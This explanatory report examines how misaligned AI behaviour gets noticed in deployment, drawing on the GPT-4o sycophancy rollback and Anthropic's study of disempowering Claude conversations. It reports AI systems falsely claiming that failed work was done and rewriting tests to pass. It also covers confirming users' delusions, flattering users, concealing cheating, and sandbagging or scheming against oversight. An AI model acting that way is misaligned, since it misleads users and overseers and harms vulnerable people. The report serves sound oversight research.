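# Noticing misaligned AI behavior in deployment as capabilities outgrow human evaluation

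## What it takes for misbehavior to be noticed

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, and increasingly computer code and actions, in response to written instructions. Developers test each model before deploying it, which means releasing it for everyday use in products such as the chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from its developer, OpenAI. At that scale, models receive requests that no test included. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for checks that continue after release, partly because some worrying behavior may emerge only in situations unlike those in training.

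When a deployed model does something that its users or developer did not intend, somebody has to notice before anybody can correct it. Developers may not notice in time, even if the model makes no effort to hide what it did. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model openly flatter users, and that the company recognized the problem only after release. Why might nobody notice misbehavior that a model does not hide?

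### Misbehavior with and without concealment

Misaligned behavior, or misbehavior, is conduct by an AI system that goes against what its user or developer intends, whatever the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, defines misalignment slightly differently, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. People can't observe a propensity directly, so they have to infer misalignment from conduct. Some misbehavior is obvious, such as the survey's example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. Other misbehavior is harder to notice. If a coding assistant skips a third of a job and reports the job finished, the user may not find out for weeks.

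Undisguised misbehavior is misbehavior that the model does not strategically conceal from its overseers. Scheming is the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that the developer or user did not intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) makes much the same distinction by defining scheming as misalignment combined with covertness. In the paper's terms, a system is misaligned if its goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers, and covert if it conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight. For example, an agent that deletes a folder against instructions and reports this in its summary shows misalignment without covertness, while a model that deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities for some purpose of its own shows both.

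The line is less clear when a model writes a misleading report without planning to deceive. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes an AI that had to set up new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI said the task was done. When the user found the machines badly configured and asked about it, the AI turned out to know about the failure. A model that planned to deceive would have had some reason to keep up the story at that point.

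The essay's explanation is a guess about training. Developers train models partly by scoring their outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well. Reward hacking means earning a high score, in training or on a task, in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model that is rewarded when a program passes the tests can rewrite the tests. If graders cannot tell whether hard-to-check work is finished or only confidently described as finished, training will favor confident descriptions, and the habit can carry over into deployment without any intent on the model's part.

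Reports of this kind count as undisguised misbehavior because nothing in them suggests a strategy. That classification depends on an inference about causes, which can be unreliable. Redwood Research also describes a setup in which an AI could stop work only after printing a statement that it had gone through an entire checklist, and the AI sometimes printed this falsely. Anyone who relies on such a false statement is misinformed whether or not the AI had a strategy.

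### Four steps from event to recognition

Between a failure and the moment the responsible organization understands it, four things have to happen. Someone or something looks at the output. The person or system looking recognizes it as wrong. A report goes to somebody who can act. Finally, somebody joins that report with others like it and traces them to the model. Each step can fail even when everything before it went well, so the chance that a given failure gets all the way through is a product of conditional probabilities:

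$$P(\text{noticed}) = P(L)\times P(R \mid L)\times P(S \mid L,R)\times P(T \mid L,R,S)$$

Here *L* stands for looking, *R* for recognizing, *S* for sending a report and *T* for tracing it to the model.

Suppose a model fails 1,000 times in a million uses and users read every answer, so that P(L) is 1. If users recognize 90% of the failures and report 5% of those they recognize, the developer can expect 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 45 reports. If they recognize only 2% of the failures and still report 5% of those, the expected number drops to 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, even though the model fails just as often and hides nothing in either case.

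One report is also only an average. If users act independently of one another, there is a 37% chance that no report arrives and about a 26% chance that two or more arrive, which is the least a developer would need to suspect a pattern. Encouraging people to complain helps little, since doubling the reporting rate to 10% raises the average only to two reports. In practice the steps influence one another, though the formula holds either way. People probably report alarming answers more readily than ones that seem slightly off, so flagrant failures are more likely than subtle ones to get through several of the steps.

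The material available for review depends on the system. A transcript records a conversation or working session, including any calls the model makes to tools such as a search engine or a file system. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps by itself toward a goal, the whole sequence of steps is its trajectory. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, that a typical agent trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls. A user who reads only the closing summary sees very little of such a trajectory.

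Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text, before they answer or act. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking that the model can produce a long internal chain of thought before it responds. Outsiders do not get the raw text. When Williams and colleagues checked conversations for misaligned actions, such as deceiving a user about tool use, they gave the checking model the full reasoning, so it had evidence that the user never saw.

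Some use of a model is never inspected. Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT covered only users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement. It excluded temporary chats, corporate accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from other companies' software and from OpenAI's coding agent. There are good reasons for each exclusion, including privacy, but the study could not have found a failure that occurred only with attached files.

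Recognition depends on what the person looking wants and knows. Users and developers can want different things, and a user who likes an answer has little reason to complain that it breaks the developer's rules. Training can also make misbehavior harder to recognize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. This effect lowers P(R | L) even if the model isn't scheming.

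AI reviewers, like people, may recognize a problem without reporting it. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that had to merge several attempts at one task and describe how they differed. One attempt involved blatant cheating. The AI did not clearly flag the cheating in its description, but immediately acknowledged it when asked.

Outsiders see less of tracing than of any other step. Reports of a real failure arrive mixed with unrelated complaints. In the hypothetical example, if users also complain about one in every thousand of the 999,000 sound answers, the developer receives 999 unrelated complaints and has to find the 45 real reports, or the one, among them. Identifying the right cause is also difficult. Williams and colleagues found that, across the GPT-5-series models they studied, rates of misbehavior often varied more during a single model's lifetime than between one model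 and its successor. They caution that OpenAI was changing other things during those periods, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation). A jump in complaints the week after a release may therefore have little to do with the new model.

### Four channels

A channel is a route by which misbehavior comes to someone's attention. Four of them matter in deployment.

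**User reports** come from the person who gave the instruction, who usually sees the answer as soon as the model produces it and can press a thumbs-down button, write to the company or post a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point to a failure of a coding agent at the software company Replit, which people first reported on the social network X and which forced the company to update the agent. Users know better than anyone what they asked for, but each sees only their own conversations and can't tell whether a failure is a one-off or part of a pattern.

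In **monitoring**, the developer or the business that runs the system checks records of real use, either live or afterwards. People cannot read millions of transcripts, so they leave most of the reading to a monitor, a system that flags suspected misbehavior and is usually another AI model. Williams and colleagues, for example, wrote a separate instruction for each of 20 categories of misbehavior and had a GPT-5 model label the last response in each conversation. A monitor is judged by its sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it catches, and by its false positives, which are the harmless cases it flags. A monitor with a fixed list of categories may miss whatever is not on the list, so the same team also ran a separate automated audit to search for new kinds of misbehavior.

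**Red-teaming** means deliberately trying to provoke misbehavior in order to find it, and either people or AI models can do it. Much of it happens before release, and testers create the situations in which they observe the model. They can target a failure that might take millions of ordinary conversations to appear by chance. Their results give only limited information about how often the failure occurs in normal use, because they chose inputs likely to cause problems. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it used red-teaming for frontier models and for models that introduced risky new product surfaces, which left more routine updates to other checks.

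**Incident reporting** means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system has failed or been misused. Companies, regulators and curators of public databases do this only after someone has recognized a case. It mainly helps with the tracing step, since a database can bring together reports from people who don't know of one another. Shaffer Shane and colleagues criticize the existing databases because many entries come from news stories, which favor novel, emotive and visibly harmful incidents over technical ones, and because entries can take days, weeks or even months to appear.

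### Four kinds of failure that are hard to notice

Undisguised failures go unnoticed for different reasons, so it helps to sort them by the step at which they are missed. A single failure can belong to more than one category.

People can read the output of a **subtle** failure and see nothing wrong, because each output taken alone is acceptable or nearly so. For example, an assistant that summarizes scientific papers might tend to leave out results that count against a paper's main claim. Each summary would read well and contain no false sentences. Only someone who compared many summaries with the originals could notice the slant, and the assistant was supposed to save people that work.

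A **slow-acting** failure causes harm that doesn't appear in the record of the conversation. If the user makes a bad decision a month later, or comes to rely more and more on the chatbot over a year, a reviewer can read the whole transcript and find no sign of harm. A thumbs-up doesn't reveal it either, because it records how the answer felt at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces a statement the company made after the GPT-4o update, admitting that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. More feedback of the same sort would not have helped much, since users give it before the consequences arrive.

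A **rare** failure is likely to go unnoticed because reviewers check too few conversations to include it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. The chance that such a sample contains even one instance is a little under 10%, so even a perfect monitor would usually miss it. Yet with 500 million weekly users, the failure would happen about 50 times a week if each person had just one conversation. The researchers' method, which replays real conversations with an unreleased model, needs both a large enough sample and an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehavior in it.

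An **expert-level** failure may be a plain error in the output, but recognizing it takes skill that few people have or more time than anyone has set aside. Examples include a flawed step in a long proof and a badly designed experiment in a polished write-up. Handing the review to another AI helps only in part. In the experience described in a Redwood Research essay, AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when they had not been told to look for it and what kind to look for, and they sometimes believed write-ups that presented failed work as successful. According to the essay, many of today's cruder versions of the problem will probably fade within a year or so, but similar misbehavior will probably persist on tasks where human experts often disagree, no program can verify the result, and checking the work may be hardly easier than doing it.

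## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through OpenAI's whole review process before release, but ordinary users noticed almost at once that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, so most users got the new version without choosing it.

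### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, their New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

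Complaints began immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet and the model responded with enthusiasm. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* mentions another screenshot that appeared to show ChatGPT telling a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication.

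OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and user feedback. On Sunday, April 27, by BGR's count about 48 hours after the announcement, Altman conceded on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic and annoying. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI then published a short statement, followed by a much fuller account on May 2. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) compared the fuller account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. That account is the company's own, and it differs on one point from what employees told the Times.

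### What the checks measured

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so testing for it was feasible.

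The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get something harmful out of the model, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A user who gets praise for a bad business plan is not malicious and does not appear to be in danger. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

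OpenAI then ran small A/B tests, which compare users who get the new version with users who keep the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. One of these, which employees called HH, stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

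The flattery probably did show up in the A/B tests, but as an improvement. A thumbs-up doesn't show why a user liked a response, and the data don't distinguish users who return because the chatbot is useful from those who return because it flatters them. Testing on more people would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

People liked HH in testing but mocked it a few days later. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that people prefer flattering answers in a side-by-side comparison but find them too much when every answer flatters. Her guess fits the preference data, but it fits the daily-return data less well, since people who come back every day have presumably had plenty of flattery already.

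Both results may also have been accurate but come from different people. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, while a small minority of users can cause a public outcry. If one user in 100,000 complains publicly, a test group of 100,000 would produce about one complaint, too few to notice, but 500 million weekly users would produce about 5,000. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's most vocal users, which is consistent with this explanation.

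A warning did come from what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend time talking to a new model before each launch. OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some said the model felt slightly off and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. But according to the employees who spoke to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people inside OpenAI had recognized the problem before release, and the failure was in how the company responded to the warning.

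OpenAI chose to release the update because its scores were good, even though a few expert testers disliked how it felt. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is fairly sympathetic. He estimates that a release involves perhaps hundreds of signals, nearly all of them favorable in this case, and notes that new models often feel strange in ways that are hard to pin down. A company that stopped for every vague objection would release very little. Still, the testers were the only people asked to judge the model's manner as a whole, and OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than ratings that flattery could raise.

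### Approval as both training signal and test

The problem arose in post-training, when developers shape the behavior of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Part of OpenAI's post-training is reinforcement learning, which scores each response by combining several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

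A simplified version shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a main score and a user-approval score:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}$$

The numbers in this example are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own. A frank answer gets 0.7 on the main score and 0.6 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.8. The total gives weight *w* to the user score and the rest to the main score. The frank answer scores higher both at *w* = 0, by 0.7 to 0.5, and at *w* = 0.4, by 0.66 to 0.62. Some other change, perhaps a better memory of the user, could then make flattery more pleasing and raise its user score to 1.0. That makes no difference at *w* = 0, but at *w* = 0.4 the flattering answer now scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.66, and training starts to push the model toward it.

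An engineer who tried either change alone would have seen nothing wrong. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial but may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler account, staff found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

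Another weakness of thumbs ratings is that the person who rates the answer is always the one who wrote the prompt. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suggests that this probably leads to sycophancy. Unlike a stranger, the author of a business plan has a stake in hearing that it is brilliant. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. Thumbs-down is more informative because people click it out of frustration.

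User approval thus helped cause the problem and was also used to check for it. Behavior that the model had learned in training to earn a thumbs-up would tend to earn one in the A/B test as well. Such a test is still useful for finding failures that annoy people immediately, such as rudeness or broken answers, but it is poor at detecting problems with behavior people enjoy, including some conversations that harm them.

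### Why users noticed so quickly

User reports worked well here because the change came overnight and the flattery was blatantly excessive. People could compare Saturday's ChatGPT with the one they had used on Wednesday. Nobody needs business training to see that a soggy cereal cafe is a bad idea, and strangers could see the problem from a single screenshot without reading the rest of the conversation. The screenshots were also funny, which probably helped them spread.

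Tracing the problem was just as easy. Everyone had received the same update at about the same time, and Altman had announced it, so the update was the obvious cause when people who did not know one another made the same complaint. Altman had noticed the complaint by Friday, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025).

In a blog post, Goedecke argues that users objected to the update because its flattery was too heavy to be convincing, at least to jaded engineers who knew AI well, and not because they disliked sycophancy itself. The A/B results lend him some support, since users in those tests preferred the flattering version. If he is right, a model that flattered more subtly would have drawn fewer complaints and possibly better ratings.

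### A smaller or slower shift

Something close to that milder case happened at OpenAI. The version it restored, which employees called GG, dated from late March, and Altman's remark about the last couple of updates covered it too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, and it was, compared with HH. The company also adjusted the system prompt, though it later acknowledged that system prompts affect a model's outputs less than post-training does.

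OpenAI had received warnings about the milder behavior before HH existed. In March, Altman and other company leaders got puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, though the senders were delighted and made no complaint. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

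In 2025 the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of these crises might have happened with a less agreeable model, so the cases can't establish how much harm GG caused, but they show that serious trouble could build up in private conversations without anything like the outcry that ended HH in a weekend. OpenAI took about three days to recognize HH as a failure, but about a month to recognize the sycophancy, counting from GG's release in late March.

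A gradual shift could be even harder to catch. Suppose each of ten updates raised the share of flattering answers by two percentage points, taking it from 10% to 30%. Each A/B test would compare a version with the previous one and show a tiny difference, probably with slightly higher approval. Users would have no striking before-and-after comparison to post and no single release to blame. To see the whole drift, OpenAI would have to measure sycophancy directly and compare each new model with a fixed standard.

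### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

In its May 2 account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned to give testers' impressions more weight, release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Stanford's Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would probably require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

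OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, gives the clearest sign of progress. On an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests, the share that were sycophantic was 69% lower than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. Measuring sycophancy in A/B tests might well have stopped HH, because it assesses what the model wrote and not only whether people liked it.

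These figures are relative to GPT-4o, a low bar, and OpenAI did not say how common sycophancy remained. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This is a much better signal than thumbs-ups, but it can have a similar flaw. If the score and the tests miss the same subtle flattery, the score won't penalize it in training and the tests won't detect it.

Sycophancy that develops over a conversation is a separate problem. In June and July 2025, Anthropic tested its own public models and OpenAI's in long simulated conversations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model except OpenAI's o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. Some models validated what looked like delusions. They usually pushed back at first and suggested that the simulated user seek help, then became encouraging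 a few turns after the user ignored the suggestion. The tests put models in unusual situations, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but all of these models were already on the market. OpenAI's offline test uses a fixed set of messages, so it may miss sycophancy that develops as the model and the user react to each other.

OpenAI also released GPT-5 without evaluation sets for emotional reliance, saying in the system card that it was still researching emotional dependency. Those evaluations arrived with OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the default model of October 3 with that of August 15. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and says the effort cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The August model had come through the new sycophancy tests but evidently still needed considerable work. OpenAI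 has since experimented with replaying real conversations on unreleased models, which could expose some problems that a prepared test set misses.

A test also has to change decisions, and the commercial pressure that favored HH remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that the company didn't withdraw it from ChatGPT until February 2026, when it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model.

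## Conversations that users like and may later regret

ChatGPT users turned against GPT-4o's flattery within days, but someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice may need months to find out whether the advice was good. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could cause this slower harm. They analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

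### Beliefs, values and actions

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might falsely convince them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might leave the facts alone but pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they otherwise wouldn't. Or the person, short of time, might ask the chatbot to draft their comment to the authorities and then submit a position they don't hold. This definition covers individuals, not the gradual loss of human influence over institutions.

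A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured potential:

- **Reality distortion potential** means that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs.
- **Value judgment distortion potential** means that the user hands moral judgments over to the AI.
- **Action distortion potential** means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on values.

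A conversation can have this potential without causing harm. The researchers compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, but may still act entirely in the patient's interest.

Each measure is rated none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, a chatbot's failure to correct a mistaken statistic is rated mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is rated severe. For actions, a user asking "should I send this now?" is rated mild, and a user outsourcing many decisions across different areas of life is rated severe.

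### How the classification worked

The team analyzed the 1.5 million conversations with Clio, a tool in which AI models read the conversations and staff see only statistics and summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as coding help, and kept 110,233, about 7% of the total. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on the three measures and on four risk factors, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI. It also wrote short descriptions of what the user and the chatbot did. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group without quoting anyone at length.

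To check Opus 4.5's ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The two sets of ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. In a separate check, the small model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three measures.

A one-level rating error matters a lot when the top level is rare. About 1 in 245 conversations got a moderate rating for reality distortion potential, and 1 in 1,300 got a severe one. If Opus had rated one in ten moderate cases one level too high, those errors would make up more than half of the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and it seems safest to read them as orders of magnitude.

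### How often, and about what

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations (the 1 in 1,300 above). In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts the severe rate at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 on each measure. The researchers calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential.

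Personal topics accounted for much of the problem. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health and about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. A reviewer who sampled Claude's traffic at random would spend much of their time reading conversations where the problem is rare.

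The group summaries describe the severe cases. Some users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. Others asked for a verdict on a partner, and Claude called the partner toxic or narcissistic after hearing only one side of the story. In the action category, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. The users saw everything Claude wrote, and most of them had asked for it.

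That makes it harder to say whose intentions the chatbot went against. Confirming a delusion plainly goes against what Anthropic wants from Claude, but a user who writes "tell me what to say" gets what they intended, at least at that moment. Anthropic concludes that people gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude complied when it could have redirected them, so reducing flattery would solve only part of the problem.

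### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Claude's users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. About 80% of ratings were positive. The share was even higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential, on all three measures and consistently across topics.

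The higher ratings don't prove that users liked the risky part, because a rating covers the whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. People who rate conversations are also self-selected. Still, if users had noticed the problem and minded it, the ratings should have been lower.

For a developer that relies on user reports, high ratings for these conversations are worse than no ratings. Suppose 100 people get confident advice about a relationship and 85 of them click thumbs-up, compared with a baseline of 80. Over the next year, 20 of the 85 come to regret what they did. Few people change old ratings, so the developer's records still show 85% approval, while a survey at the end of that year would show 65%.

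The researchers also found some direct evidence of regret. They looked for signs within a conversation that distortion had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or wished they hadn't followed the advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. In the conversations with signs of distorted actions, people had typically sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to partners, exes or relatives, and then came back upset. One summary includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

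In the feedback data, users rated conversations with signs of distorted actions well below the baseline. That fits the idea that approval drops once the consequences arrive, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because expressions of regret were among the signs that put a conversation in this group, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Ratings also fell for distorted value judgments, but the researchers never found a clear example to check their classifier against, and it detected no cases in the main sample.

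By contrast, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations above the baseline, and most expressed continued belief, not regret. Some of them had lost money or damaged relationships. Waiting longer before asking for a rating would not help much here, because these users no longer see the problem they would have to report.

The true rates of regret are probably higher than the measured rates, because users were counted only if they recognized the mistake and returned to the same conversation to say so. Most people who regret a breakup presumably don't go back to tell the chatbot.

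### Would training correct for it?

Developers often use a preference model, trained on people's choices between answers, to provide the reward signal in post-training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers would also favor disempowering ones.

They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Opus 4.5 judged which answers were disempowering. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which takes *N* answers and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. If a share *p* of the answers is disempowering and the draws are independent, the chance that the kept answer is disempowering depends on the preference model:

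$$\text{always avoids: } p^N \qquad \text{indifferent: } p \qquad \text{always prefers: } 1-(1-p)^N$$

With a hypothetical *p* of 40% and *N* = 8, these come to about 0.07%, 40% and 98%. Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one, and the rate hardly changed as *N* grew. So it did not favor the behavior the way the thumbs-up data appeared to, but training with it would not remove the behavior either.

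How bad that is depends on whether the judge was right about which answers were disempowering. In one published example, a tired user with a report due at 5 p.m. hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to just decide what to do next. Both answers recommend eating first, then returning to the report. The one that gives plain orders scored 0.838. The other, which adds that the user knows their own situation better, scored −0.139 and counts as avoiding disempowerment. Many people would prefer the plain orders and not be harmed by them. The researchers noticed that the judge sometimes treated answers with identical advice differently only because one had a phrase like "but you know best", and they say the real effect may be smaller than the measured one.

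### One transcript at a time

Clio examined each conversation in isolation, so it can miss harm that builds up across conversations. A user might ask Claude every few days how to answer a message from her sister. Each time she hands over one small decision, which would probably be rated mild, but by the end of the year she may not have written to her sister unaided for months. Together the conversations might well fit the definition of severe, though no single one does. A more accurate classifier judging conversations separately would still rate each one mild.

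Rates per conversation also don't show how many people are affected. If every user ran the same risk, someone with 300 conversations a year would have about a 21% chance of at least one with severe reality distortion potential. If the same few people have such conversations every day, far fewer are affected, but much more seriously. In OpenAI figures quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT were five times as common among people active in a given week (0.15%) as among messages (0.03%).

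Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and it suggests studying each user's conversations together instead. That would mean linking a person's conversations about health, money and marriage into one record, which is more intrusive than anything Clio does now. Even a complete record would leave out what happens outside the chats, so it would show that the user asked about her sister 80 times but not whether the two still speak.

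### A rise with several possible causes

Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest increase around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time. But the rates climbed gradually over months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump.

The mix of people and conversations in the data may also have changed. As models improve, fewer users send a thumbs-down over broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. Personal topics became more common in the data, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or the same people may have become more open with the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues could not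 separate these possibilities.

Other research gives some reason to doubt that the models were the main cause. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models from different release dates and found only a small, statistically insignificant increase since 2024. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot and found clear trends in the user population as a whole, but individual users' habits barely changed. If Claude's users are similar, the rise may be due more to changes in who was using the chatbot than to longtime users becoming dependent on it. But Copilot is a different product, and averages could hide a small group whose behavior changed a lot.

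### Studies that follow people

People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Researchers have to go back and ask people what happened to them afterwards.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen so that uncritical approval could do some harm.

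After each session, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better and found the conversation more helpful than people in the other chatbot groups. Over the three weeks, however, they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Their lower satisfaction seemed to come from how closely the chatbot matched friends and family in making them feel understood.

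The effect is small, and three weeks is a short time. No participant could have reported this harm, because someone who scores 5.51 cannot know that they might have scored 5.70 with a different chatbot. Only a comparison between randomly assigned groups reveals the difference. In a separate experiment by the same team, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so letting users pick the chatbot's style would probably not solve the problem.

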